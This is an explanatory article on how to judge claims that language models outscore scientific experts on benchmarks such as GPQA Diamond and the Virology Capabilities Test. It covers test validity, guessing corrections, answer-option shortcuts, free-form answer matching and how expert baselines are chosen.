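# How to judge claims that AI models outperform scientific experts

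## What it means to say that a model outscores experts

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions in ordinary language. Developers, government bodies and universities test these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. Some scientific benchmarks also have an expert baseline, which is the score of human specialists on the same test. Since 2024, several reports have placed models above that baseline on science questions and on questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. The score gap is the model's score minus the expert baseline.

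Two of the best-known results include figures for both models and experts. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model of that name scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. OpenAI had earlier put the expert baseline for GPQA at 70%. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, covers systems released up to October 2025 and includes a privately written set of biology questions.

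| Test | What the test-taker does | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answers multiple-choice questions in the sciences | GPT-6 Astra 96.0%, experts 70% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Solves practical problems from virology laboratories | Leading models score well above expert virologists |
| UK AI Security Institute's biology questions | Answers more than 280 open-ended questions | Best model about 61%, experts 38% |
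| BrainBench | Tells real neuroscience findings from altered ones | Models choose the real finding more often than neuroscientists do |

The reversal was quick. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA appeared in November 2023, and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. On 1 September 2026, the top model on *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard run by the independent testing company Vals AI, had a score of 95.45%. The company no longer runs the test on new models because so many now score near the maximum.

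All four results are about scores. Most readers draw a conclusion about ability from them, but that inference takes several steps.

### From an ability to a claim

Several of these tests try to measure skill at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. In one common mishap, a biology student runs a polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which makes many copies of a chosen stretch of DNA, and then runs the product through a gel. The copies should show up as a bright band, but the gel is blank. An experienced colleague troubleshoots by asking how long the enzyme sat on the bench and suggesting that the student repeat the run alongside a sample that is known to work.

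The ability a test is meant to measure is called the construct. Nobody can observe it directly, so test designers measure performance on a task instead. They might turn the blank gel into a question with four possible causes, group it with questions about ninety-nine other failed experiments, and count how often a test-taker picks the cause listed as correct in the answer key. Someone then uses the percentage to claim that a model troubleshoots better than biologists. This reasoning links four things: the ability, the task, the score and the claim.

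*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same chain, but calls the ability the "phenomenon" and the scoring rule the "metric". Its worked example is GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of word problems with short answers, and the metric is an exact match with the right number. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, with some reservations. Scores have probably risen over time partly because models had already been trained on the questions, and the benchmark came without an analysis of the errors that models make. They also ask for greater clarity where people stretch the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

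Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about the ability the test is meant to measure. A test can fall short in two basic ways.

A test may reward something other than the ability it is meant to measure, which the testing literature calls construct-irrelevant variance. If a question asks why a PCR gel is blank and three of the four causes offered are absurd, a test-taker can find the right one by elimination and know very little about PCR. A test may also leave out part of the ability, which is called construct underrepresentation. Because the written question already describes the gel, the test-taker doesn't have to examine it, decide which of six possible causes to test first in the time left, or pipette the repeat run without making a new mistake.

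Criterion validity, a narrower and more practical concept, is the degree to which a test score predicts an outcome that matters outside the test. Here the outcome would be a visible band, so the test has criterion validity if people who score well on the hundred questions rescue more failed PCRs than people who score badly. (Bean and colleagues call this "predictive validity" and use "criterion validity" for agreement with other tests.) Only outcomes measured in a laboratory can show whether a test has criterion validity, because a test can lack it and still look sensible to specialists.

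A claim can go further than the score supports even when the test is good. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* states in a heading that models have far surpassed PhD-level expertise "in chemistry and biology", but the paragraph below makes that claim only for biology and describes chemistry as "fast catching up". It also warns that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" to match the laboratory support that PhD researchers give. Someone who reads only the heading would think that models surpass experts in both sciences generally, when the evidence below it is that they outscore experts on one set of biology questions.

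### Validity for the model and for the expert

A comparison measures both the model and the people, so the test has to be valid for both. A fault can therefore matter more or less than it would in a test of the model alone.

Suppose the model would score 60% and the experts 40% on a flawless version of the hundred troubleshooting questions, a gap of 20 points. Now suppose that ten of the questions both would otherwise miss contain an accidental hint. If both the model and the experts use the hints, their scores rise to 70% and 50%. Both scores now overstate troubleshooting ability, but the gap is still 20 points. If only the model uses the hints, perhaps because the right option tends to be the longest and the model has learned that pattern from thousands of other exams, the scores are 70% and 40%. The gap is now 30 points, and 10 of those points come from the hints rather than from troubleshooting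 ability.

The same 30-point gap can also arise when test conditions lower the experts' score. Experts who reach the PCR question late in the evening, after ninety other questions, might lose ten points to fatigue and score 30% against the model's 60%. Faults in a test can also lower the model's score. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed asked for answers in a structured format such as JSON, a notation for data, and they point out that models can find these formats difficult in themselves. A model that can explain why the gel is blank but makes a mistake in the notation gets no credit.

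In general:

observed gap = true gap + (effect of the fault on the model − effect of the fault on the experts)

The bracket is zero if the two effects are equal. Otherwise, the gap rises or falls by the difference between them. A critic of a claim that a model outscores experts therefore has to show that a flaw in the test affects the model and the experts differently, and a defender has to show that it does not.

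"Equal" here means equal in percentage points, and a fault can affect both sides alike without meeting that condition. Suppose the answer key is wrong on a random tenth of the questions, and neither side ever picks the wrongly keyed answer. Each side then loses a tenth of its own score. The model drops from 60% to 54% and the experts from 40% to 36%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 18.

Leaving part of a skill out of a test also affects the comparison, and can distort it more than hints do. For example, suppose troubleshooting is half reasoning from a written description, where the model leads by 60% to 40%, and half judgement at the bench, where the experts would lead by 70% to 20%. A test of the whole skill would put the experts ahead, 55% to 40%. A test of only the written half would put the model ahead by 20 points, which would be the wrong conclusion about troubleshooting even if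 every answer were marked correctly.

Evaluators already use this reasoning. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen explain how the UK AI Security Institute uses a second language model to mark open-ended answers. The institute checks the automated marker for reliability, meaning how often it agrees with a human expert, and separately for bias, meaning whether it is harsher on human answers or on those of particular models. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen argue that a marker with imperfect reliability still permits a fair comparison as long as it is not biased. For each substantially new model, experts typically mark 50 of its answers per question set, and the institute compares their marks with the automated ones. This is a sensible safeguard against faulty marking, but not against the many other faults a comparison can have.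 For example, it cannot detect a difference that arose when the experts and the model wrote their answers.

### Points, ratios and the share of experts beaten

Even a soundly measured gap can look large or modest depending on whether it is expressed as a ratio or in percentage points. The UK AI Security Institute reports its biology result as "+0.6" relative to the expert baseline, and in its summary as exceeding the baseline "by up to 60%". This must be a ratio, because the Institute's chart places the models of 2022 at −0.4, and no model can score 40 percentage points below a baseline of 38%. The best model therefore scored about 1.6 times 38%, or 61%, which is about 23 points above the baseline, not 60. The Institute's statement that models are "up to 90% better" than experts at troubleshooting is also a ratio. With experts at 44%, it implies a model score a little under 84% and a gap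 of just under 40 points.

The choice of measure can reorder results. On GPQA Diamond, the model leads experts by 26 percentage points, slightly more than the 23-point gap the Institute found in biology. But the ratio of the model's score to the experts' is much smaller on GPQA Diamond, 1.37 against 1.6, partly because no model can exceed 100%, so a baseline of 70% caps the ratio at 1.43. The GPQA Diamond gap looks large again if we count errors instead, because the experts miss 30 questions in a hundred and the model misses four.

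Ratios also depend on the baseline. The Institute's chart gives 38% for biology, while the text of its *5 key findings* says that biology PhD holders average 40–50% on the same questions. Against a baseline of 50%, a model that scored 61% would lead by 11 points, a ratio of 1.22.

A third way to express the gap is the share of experts the model beats. This requires each expert's score, and it can differ sharply between panels with the same average. Suppose a model scores 61% and ten experts average 38%. If all ten score between 34% and 42%, the model beats every one. If seven score 26% and three score 66%, the model loses to three of them. Those three matter more than the average to someone with a blank gel who is deciding whether to ask the model or the best person in the building. The most useful report gives the model's score, the experts' average and the spread among the experts, since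 a reader can work out all the other measures from these.

### How often benchmark authors check validity

Most benchmark papers do not give enough information for this kind of analysis. The broadest evidence on this point is a review by Bean and colleagues, led from the University of Oxford and published in November 2025. The review started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search of titles and abstracts reduced these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, then screened out clearly irrelevant articles, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. They coded each one on 21 items covering the phenomenon, the task, the metric and the claims.

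Of the 445 benchmarks, 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. At most 16% can therefore have had both, which is the least a reader would want before drawing conclusions from a gap between model and expert. Just over half (53.4%) had some evidence of construct validity, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Although 78.2% defined what they were measuring, nearly half of those definitions were contested.

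The 53.4% is a generous count because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design better captured what users want, as well as papers that tested real tasks. The coding also required judgement, and in a random sample of 46 papers, each read by two reviewers, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages are therefore best taken as approximate. The review covers only conference papers, so it excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review, benchmarks that appear in specialist scientific venues, and private question sets like the Institute's. It shows what is normal in the field but cannot establish whether any one of the four tests in the table is valid.

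The missing statistics do not always matter. On 198 questions, a score of 96% has a standard error of about 1.4 points from the choice of questions alone. The top five models on the Vals AI leaderboard are within 1.5 points, or three questions, of each other, so their order means very little. A 26-point lead over experts is far too large for this error to explain. Whether errors in the experts' score could explain it depends on who the experts were and how many of them took the test.

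### Estimating validity from the scores themselves

Bean and colleagues ask authors to argue for validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), by one of the review's authors, proposes measuring it. The paper starts from two conditions that psychologists have long used. Tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and more strongly than they do with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). For example, models' scores on questions about failed PCRs should correlate with their scores on questions about failed cell cultures. If they correlate just as strongly with scores on French history questions, the PCR questions may be measuring only general ability.

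The standard tool is the latent factor model, x = Lf + e, where x is the list of one test-taker's scores, f is a shorter list of hidden abilities, L is a grid of weights for how strongly each ability affects each score, and e is the error specific to each test. Kearns argues that this model works poorly for LLMs because larger LLMs tend to be better at nearly everything, so the "ability" it extracts is often a proxy for size. The proposed alternative, the structured capabilities model, makes the hidden abilities depend on the logarithm of an LLM's size and uses an S-shaped curve for scores, which level off near the floor and the ceiling.

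Kearns fitted both versions to the results of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. In the standard version, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. In the new version, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%, and Kearns reads them as distinct abilities, ranging from simple counting and parsing to keeping track of many steps. A third version, with the S-shaped curve but no term for size, produced almost the same split, so the curve seems to contribute more to this split than Kearns suggests. In predicting scores on held-out tests, the new version had a lower average error than a method based on scaling laws (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant.

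A larger limitation of the proposal, for comparisons with experts, is that no humans took part. Correlations among thousands of models can show that two tests measure the same thing in models, but not that they do so in a biologist, and Kearns warns against assuming that models and people are built alike in this respect. A full version of the method would need many experts to take many tests, which is expensive. Until someone funds that, the practical course is to look for unequal effects one at a time.

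The order of those checks follows the chain. Question format comes first because it can raise one side's score even if that side knows no more biology. Then come checks on who the experts were, how many there were, what conditions they worked under, and whether the answer key was right. Next is contamination, the model's exposure to the questions or answers in training or through a web search during the test. These checks determine how large the gap really is. Two further checks concern what the gap measures. One separates recall of published protocols from reasoning about a failure that nobody has written up. The other examines criterion validity, which is whether good written answers lead to results in the lab, such as a band on the gel.

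## Testing whether the question format helps the model

Diagnosing a blank PCR gel from a description is easier for a biologist who is given a list of four causes, because they only need to pick the best one instead of coming up with one themselves. The list makes the task easier for a model too, but not necessarily by the same amount.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) formally distinguishes producing an answer from choosing one. Every question has a set of correct answers, often a large one, because people can phrase the same point in many ways. Producing an answer means writing something that belongs to that set, while choosing one means telling a listed member of the set from the wrong options, or distractors. Anyone who can reliably tell whether an answer is correct can also pick the right option, but the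 reverse isn't true, because picking only requires judging which option looks best.

Models also work differently when they have answer options. Chandak and colleagues found that models wrote longer responses to multiple-choice questions than to the same questions without options. The models typically worked out an answer first. If it matched none of the options, they tried again or went through the options one at a time. A test-taker can therefore learn from the options that a first attempt was wrong, but a scientist with a failed experiment has no such list to check.

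A test-taker who doesn't know the answer can still choose correctly in three ways. The first is to guess, which works a quarter of the time with four options. The second is to rule out wrong options. Someone who can't explain why a gel came out blank may still know that two of the listed causes would have left a smear, and then has an even chance of picking correctly from the other two. The third is to use cues in the options. The right answer may be the odd one out, or the four options together may reveal what the question was.

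### Correcting a score for guessing

Guessing is the easiest of these to adjust for. Suppose a test-taker knows the answers to a share *p* of the questions and guesses blindly among *k* options on the rest. The expected score is

s = p + (1 − p)/k

and solving for *p* gives the standard correction for guessing:

p = (s − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k)

If a model scores 95% and experts score 70% on four-option questions, close to the published figures for GPQA Diamond, then their scores corrected for guessing are (0.95 − 0.25)/0.75, or 93.3%, for the model and (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 60%, for the experts. The correction widens the gap from 25 points to about 33.

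The correction widens the gap because the weaker side guesses more often. Out of a hundred questions, these experts guess on 40 and get 10 right by luck, while the model guesses on about seven and gets fewer than two right. For questions with k options, the correction multiplies the gap by k/(k − 1), which is 2 for two options, 4/3 for four and 10/9 for ten. This factor is always greater than 1, so the correction alone never shrinks a gap. "The model was only guessing" is therefore a poor objection to a claim that a model outscores experts.

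A better objection is that the model makes educated guesses. Suppose the model and the experts each know 60% of the answers. The experts guess blindly on the rest and score 70%, while the model rules out two distractors every time and scores 80%. The correction lowers the experts' score to 60% but the model's only to 73%, leaving a 13-point gap even though both know the same number of answers. The formula cannot detect educated guessing, so evaluators have to run experiments to find out how much the options help each side.

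### How much the options give away

The simplest experiment is to hide the question. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. They used a benchmark's own training questions if it had any, and otherwise trained the model on half of the test and scored it on the other half. The last column below applies the correction for guessing to their results, which gives a rough share of the questions that can be answered from the options alone.

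| Benchmark | Score by chance | Choices-only accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, which draws on exams for people | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder revision of MMLU | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA, an expansion of GPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |

MMLU-Pro tried to make guessing less useful by using GPT-4 Turbo to write extra distractors, which raised the number of options from four to ten. Chance accuracy fell from 25% to 10%, but choices-only accuracy rose slightly. Distractors written by a language model probably share some feature that the correct answers lack. SuperGPQA was also made with help from a language model, whereas the original GPQA took explicit steps to prevent choices-only shortcuts. The results therefore cast more doubt on SuperGPQA than on GPQA.

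A serious counterargument is that a model taking the test normally may exploit the answer options much less than a trained classifier can. When Chandak and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B with the MMLU-Pro options alone, it scored 23%, compared with 41% after special training. They also acknowledge that a model given both the question and the options does not necessarily use the shortcut.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) argues that it is sometimes harmless for a model to answer correctly from the choices alone, without seeing the question. In one example, the choices are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might use a shallow trick and choose the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling, because the other three are hard to dispose of, and then answer that question, which requires some knowledge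 of recycling.

To tell the two apart, Balepur and colleagues gave three strong models only the options and asked them to answer and to guess the original question. They counted a question as having a shortcut only if most of the models answered correctly and the guessed question did not match the real one. Another model judged whether the questions matched, agreeing with human labels 82% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the share of questions with an apparent shortcut fell from 83% to 6%. The method flagged 12% of questions in each of MMLU and MMLU-Pro.

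*BenchMarker* then scored ten models with and without the flagged questions. The ranking of the models did not change, and on most of the 12 benchmarks models did no better on flagged questions than on the others. The exception was SuperGPQA, the only one of the 12 that covers many subjects at graduate level. There the models averaged 53% on flagged questions and 47% on the rest. The gap may be a coincidence, but SuperGPQA is the benchmark closest to the tests behind claims about PhD-level ability. *BenchMarker* ranks models only against one another. If shortcuts raised every model's score by five points, the ranking would stay the same, but the models' lead over human experts would grow by up to five points.

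*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested whether 12 models could reconstruct medical questions from the answer options alone. The two best models succeeded on about 26% of questions and the weakest on 9%. A model may do this by reasoning from distinctive options or by remembering the question from its training, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two. Either way, reconstruction explains only a minority of correct answers, because each model correctly answered 56% to 71% of the questions without being able to reconstruct them.

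### What happens without the options

A more direct test is to ask the same questions again without the options. This used to be impractical because someone had to mark the answers. Chandak and colleagues propose a method they call answer matching, in which the model answers in its own words and a second model compares this answer with the one in the answer key. The second model only has to recognise whether two phrases mean the same thing, which doesn't require any scientific knowledge.

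They first tested answer matching on MATH, a set of competition problems for which software can check free-form answers. They measured each method's agreement with the software on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Answer matching reached 0.97, even when a very small model did the marking. A large model that judged answers without the key reached 0.72, and ordinary multiple choice reached only 0.26. In 85% of the cases where multiple choice disagreed with the software, it had given credit to a model that could not solve the problem without options.

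No software can check the answers to GPQA Diamond, so two of the paper's authors marked them by hand. They checked four models' answers to all 198 questions against the answer key, using web search and calculators, and spent about five minutes on each question. They also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without its options and whether it had only one correct answer, and kept the 126 questions that passed both checks. They did the same for 800 questions from MMLU-Pro and kept 493. On both benchmarks, answer matching agreed with a human marker almost as well as a second human did, while multiple choice agreed far less well.

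On those 126 questions, scores fell by over 20% across models when the options were removed, and the best model tested scored 60%. The expert baseline of 70% doesn't show that experts were still ahead, because the experts had options. The 60% figure is also old. It comes from a test of models available in mid-2025, several of which were small, cheap ones such as GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

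Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave a group of models 79 GPQA Diamond questions in both multiple-choice and free-form formats, and used a panel of five models to mark the free-form answers. The average score fell from 66% on multiple choice to 51% on free-form, and the best score fell from 91% to 77%. Practically every question was answered correctly by at least one model when the options were given, but all the models failed on the same 10 questions without them.

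If options helped only by allowing blind guesses, correcting the multiple-choice scores for guessing would predict the scores without options. The table compares these predictions with the actual scores without options. It includes medical exam questions from Nananukul and Kejriwal and a test of six chatbots on current events, with five options per question, from *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026).

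| Questions and models | With options | Predicted without options | Actual without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, average (Chen) | 66% | 55% | 51% |
| GPQA Diamond, best score (Chen) | 91% | 88% | 77% |
| Medical exams, average (Nananukul and Kejriwal) | 82% | 76% | 51% |
| News, average (*News Intermediaries*) | 87% | 84% | 70–71% |

Blind guessing could explain 11 of the 15 points that the average model lost on GPQA Diamond. But it explains only 3 points of the 14-point gap between the best scores, and about 6 of the 31 points on the medical exams. So strong models benefit from the options in some way other than blind guessing, and guessing is not the main issue for a claim about the best model.

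Elimination and cues can't be assumed to explain all of the remainder. Some multiple-choice questions stop making sense without their options. Chandak and colleagues rejected 72 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions for reasons like this, and any such questions among Chen's 79 would lower the free-form scores without showing that the models lack knowledge. Nananukul and Kejriwal used every question in their three sets, which may be one reason why the drop they found is so large. Unfamiliarity with other formats may also play a part. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) suggests it as a reason why medical models do worse when questions aren't multiple choice, particularly when they have to give a ranked list of answers.

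Models also differ in how much they lose when the answer options are removed. On the news questions, Gemini 3 Pro lost about 11% and the older, smaller GPT-4o-mini about 22%. In the medical study, scores fell by roughly 24 to 40 points, and the two largest falls were in models Google had specialised for medicine. GPT-5.6 Luna, the strongest model without options, answered about 66% of the questions correctly, against 90% with them. The 66% comes from dividing the model's total cost by its reported cost per correct answer. An average fall across models can therefore exaggerate the effect on the best one, which is usually the model in the headline.

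### The missing half of the experiment

These drops in score were all measured in models. Experts also eliminate options and notice when one looks odd, and they have had years of practice with exams. To learn how the format changes the gap between models and experts, researchers have to give both versions of the questions to both groups.

Singh, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *It is Too Many Options*, paired multiple-choice medical questions with free-form versions and tested people and three models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B) on both. Without the options, the models' scores fell by 39 points on average and the people's by 22, so the options added 17 points more to the models' scores than to the people's.

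Singh and colleagues also hid progressively more of the question text. When all of it was hidden, GPT-4o still chose the right option 37% of the time, while the free-form scores of all three models were close to zero. This suggests that cues in the options account for part of the difference between the two formats.

This is the most relevant evidence available, but it covers only medical questions and models that are now several generations old. Newer models seem to depend less on answer options. If people's scores also fell by 22 points on the questions in the 2026 medical study, the average model would have lost about 9 points more than people, and GPT-5.6 Luna only about 2 more. This comparison is rough because the questions and the people are different.

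In a study from the US National Board of Medical Examiners, Mee and Clauser found that short-answer questions were harder for people than multiple-choice questions and took longer to answer. But after an extensive review of written exams in clinical medicine, Hift concluded that well-made questions of either type appear equally good at testing higher-level thinking. This offers some reassurance about the experts' multiple-choice scores, but little about the models' scores, because the research was on people.

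Nobody appears to have given GPQA Diamond to experts without its options, but it is possible to put rough limits on the result. Chen's best score with options is 91%, which is 21 points above the expert baseline of 70%. Without options the best score is 77%. The gap then depends on how far the experts would fall:

| If experts lost | Their score would be | The model's lead would be |
|---|---|---|
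| Nothing | 70% | 7 points |
| Only their lucky guesses | 60% | 17 points |
| As much as the people in the medical study | 48% | 29 points |

The first row is unrealistic, since experts surely guess sometimes, but the model is ahead even there. That 7-point lead could be chance, because the baseline does not come from the same 79 questions, and with so few questions a score of 77% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Still, the format would have to favour the model very heavily to explain the whole lead on GPQA Diamond. A format effect could more easily reverse a smaller lead. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, the best models scored 94.7% against an expert baseline of 87%. Nananukul and Kejriwal give that baseline for multiple choice only, and a format effect half as large as the one Singh and colleagues measured would reverse the result.

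Another way to avoid the problem is to test both models and experts without answer options from the start. The UK AI Security Institute's biology questions are open-ended for both, so cues in answer options cannot explain that 23-point gap. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked models and experts to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. About 40% of the questions were multiple choice, and the rest required a written answer or a number. Experts scored about 20% and models between 14% and 26%, so the best model led by about 6 points. Models generally did worse on the written questions than on multiple choice, and worse still on the numerical ones. But each format had different questions, so the written and numerical ones may simply have been harder. Predicting experimental results is also a different ability from answering exam questions,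 so we can't attribute the small gap to format alone.

Free-form tests also have a weakness, because a marker may treat long and short answers differently. When an answer was more or less specific than the key, Chandak and colleagues accepted it only if it included everything in the key's answer. That rule is reasonable, but it favours a model that writes long answers over an expert who writes short ones. They also did not test whether a model could fool the marker by giving several answers at once. A fair comparison would set the same length limit for models and experts and ask each for a single final answer.

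Measuring test-taking skill separately would also help. In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions about an imaginary organ, the Glianorex. Neither doctors nor models can have learned facts about it, so any score above chance must come from the wording, the options or general medical reasoning. If experts and models both took a test like this, the difference between their scores would give an idea of how much the format favours one side.

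### Select-all-that-apply and option-by-option scoring

Some test designers keep the options, which are easy to mark, and try to make them less helpful to the model. The obvious way is to add distractors, but this can introduce new faults. Balepur and colleagues estimate that the share of questions with more than one correct option rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro. In one question about the change in an element's atomic number, the answer key gives "zero", but the distractor "does not change" is also correct.

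A select-all-that-apply question can have any number of correct options, and the test-taker gets credit only for choosing exactly the right ones. With four options there are 16 possible selections, so a blind guess succeeds about 6% of the time, compared with 25% when exactly one option is correct. Ruling out three options also no longer proves that the fourth is correct, so the test-taker has to judge each option separately. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports a significant drop in model accuracy on exam questions rewritten in multiple-response form, and a substantial drop on questions where no option was correct.

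In option-by-option scoring, the model receives the question with one option at a time and says whether that option is correct. It gets credit only if it accepts the right answer and rejects every distractor. Since it never sees the full list, it cannot look for the odd one out. On the MATH problems, Chandak and colleagues measured the model's accuracy at about 50% with this method, close to the 52% from answer matching. But the two methods often disagreed about which problems the model could solve, and option-by-option scoring's agreement with the software was only 0.43. It may therefore be adequate for estimating a gap between two averages but unreliable for finding out what a model can and can't do.

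Both methods are partial remedies, because the test-taker still only has to recognise the correct answer on the page. All-or-nothing credit also widens score gaps. Suppose a model judges 95% of individual options correctly and experts judge 85% correctly. If errors on the four options are independent, the model gets all four right on 0.95⁴, or 81%, of questions, and the experts on 0.85⁴, or 52%. The same knowledge therefore produces a gap of 29 points instead of 10. Accuracy per option helps in interpreting a large gap on a select-all test, and readers can ask for it if the paper doesn't report it.

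## Checking which experts were tested, and under what conditions

Even when a test's format gives no clues to the answers, the expert baseline depends on who the experts were and the conditions they worked under. A headline could describe both a virologist and a plant geneticist as PhD-level biologists. But a virologist who has half an hour and a search engine to answer a question about her own cell cultures should do better than a plant geneticist who answers the same question from memory in two minutes.

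Conditions that lower the experts' scores but not the model's widen the model's lead. A reader therefore needs to know what qualified someone as an expert, whether the questions matched each expert's specialty, and how much time, help and pay each expert received.

### What qualified someone as an expert

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the strongest attempt so far at a fair comparison. SecureBio, an organisation that works on pandemic prevention, created it with the Center for AI Safety. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the team recruited virologists through emails and at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology. Recruits needed at least one year of graduate-level research experience and averaged just under six years.

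Sixty-eight of these virologists submitted more than 500 questions based on problems from their own laboratories. Other experts then reviewed and edited each question in a double-blind process, and the team removed any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Each of the 322 remaining questions describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next, and 221 of them include an image.

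Time's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* calls the test-takers "PhD-level virologists". Their average of nearly six years' experience fits that description, since many doctorates take about that long, but the one-year minimum would also admit a second-year doctoral student. The result therefore applies to working virologists in general and is weaker evidence about the heads of leading laboratories. Only a breakdown of the scores by experience could show whether senior people do much better.

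Other research teams set different minimums. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks that involve programming, required experts to have a PhD in molecular or computational biology, or equivalent industry experience, plus at least one year of laboratory work in molecular biology and two years of Python. The researchers checked résumés to confirm this. In SciPredict, the test on predicting experimental results, 74.4% of Sehwag and colleagues' experts had doctorates, 17.9% had master's degrees and 7.7% had only bachelor's degrees, so about a quarter were not literally "PhD-level".

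The minimum standard for an expert panel depends on the claim. A government asking whether a model gives amateurs access to rare knowledge may be satisfied with a panel of ordinary postdoctoral researchers. A laboratory head deciding whether to consult the model or a colleague with twenty years of experience needs a more senior panel. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen recommend agreeing on the type of baseline in advance with the people who will use the results.

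### Whether the questions fell within each expert's specialty

Virology is too broad for anyone to master all of it, so SecureBio gave each expert only questions from the areas of expertise that person had named. The experts averaged 22.1% on these questions. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) adds that they had not written or reviewed the questions they answered. Matching the questions to each person's expertise removes the simplest objection to the comparison, that the experts failed on topics outside their field.

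The experts named their own areas of expertise, so the specialist baseline may be too low if they overclaimed. If each virologist listed four areas but had mastered only two, scoring 34% in those and 10% in the others, the average would be 22%, when the specialist baseline should be 34%. SecureBio made overclaiming less likely by asking for methods that the experts considered among their top competencies. It would be stricter to ask how many times each expert had performed a method in the past few years and count only the methods they used regularly.

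Sehwag and colleagues assigned the questions themselves by comparing each expert's field with the subfield of each task. This avoids relying on experts who overstate their expertise, but evaluators can also misjudge someone's specialty. A biochemist who has spent ten years on one family of proteins may receive questions about another. Ideally, the evaluators would assign the questions and then ask the experts to mark any outside their competence before seeing the answers.

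### Two comparisons in the VCT result

News reports about VCT usually compare the experts' score of 22.1% with the 43.8% scored by OpenAI's o3, the best model SecureBio tested in 2025. But o3's score is for the whole test, while the experts' score is for their matched subsets. SecureBio also compared o3 with each expert on the same subset of questions, and o3 outscored 94% of the experts.

| Model | Score on the whole test | Share of experts beaten on matched subsets |
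|---|---|---|
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |

The 21.7 points could be higher or lower than the matched gap, because popular specialties count for more in the experts' average than in the whole test. Suppose half the questions are about method A and half about method B, but eight in ten experts specialise in A. A model that scores 60% on A and 28% on B gets 44% on the whole test. If A counts for 80% of its score and B for 20%, as in the experts' average, it gets 53.6%, and the matched gap is 31.5 points. If the model instead scores 28% on A and 60% on B, its weighted score is 34.4% and the matched gap is 12.3 points.

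SecureBio's 94% does not have this problem, because it compares o3 with each expert on the questions that expert answered. It is the better evidence that o3 was ahead, but it does not show by how much, because an expert who lost by one question counts the same as one who lost by thirty. The most useful figure would be o3's average lead on those matched questions, which neither published number gives.

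The table also shows how much the experts varied. A quarter of them did at least as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in their own areas, even though the model scored well above the experts' average on the whole test.

The same mismatch can recur whenever someone reuses the baseline. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that the human figure for a related test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, comes from subsets chosen for each expert rather than the full set. The report also uses a revised VCT, released in July 2026, which has 279 questions. The Beam model was tested on only the 107 that need no image. A score on those 107 isn't directly comparable with the original 22.1%, which came from a different set of questions, most of them with pictures.

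It is less clear how many virologists took the original test. SecureBio counts 68 contributors and AI Frontiers counts 57, but both numbers refer to people who helped create the questions. If o3 beat 94% of the panel outright, the panel had at least 16 people, because in a smaller panel even one expert it didn't beat would bring the rounded figure below 94%. A panel of 16 would also fit the 81% and the 75%, but so would several larger panels.

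### A second virology baseline

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a much higher human baseline, an average of 40% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio. All the models in that comparison scored above the baseline, and o3 scored highest.

The two baselines, 40% and 22.1%, both come from virology questions that SecureBio supplied. OpenAI does not describe the people behind the 40% baseline or explain why it differs from the other. The two sets of questions differ in size, and OpenAI lists its version as multiple choice, while SecureBio's researchers scored VCT as a select-all-that-apply test. No source attributes the higher score to either difference.

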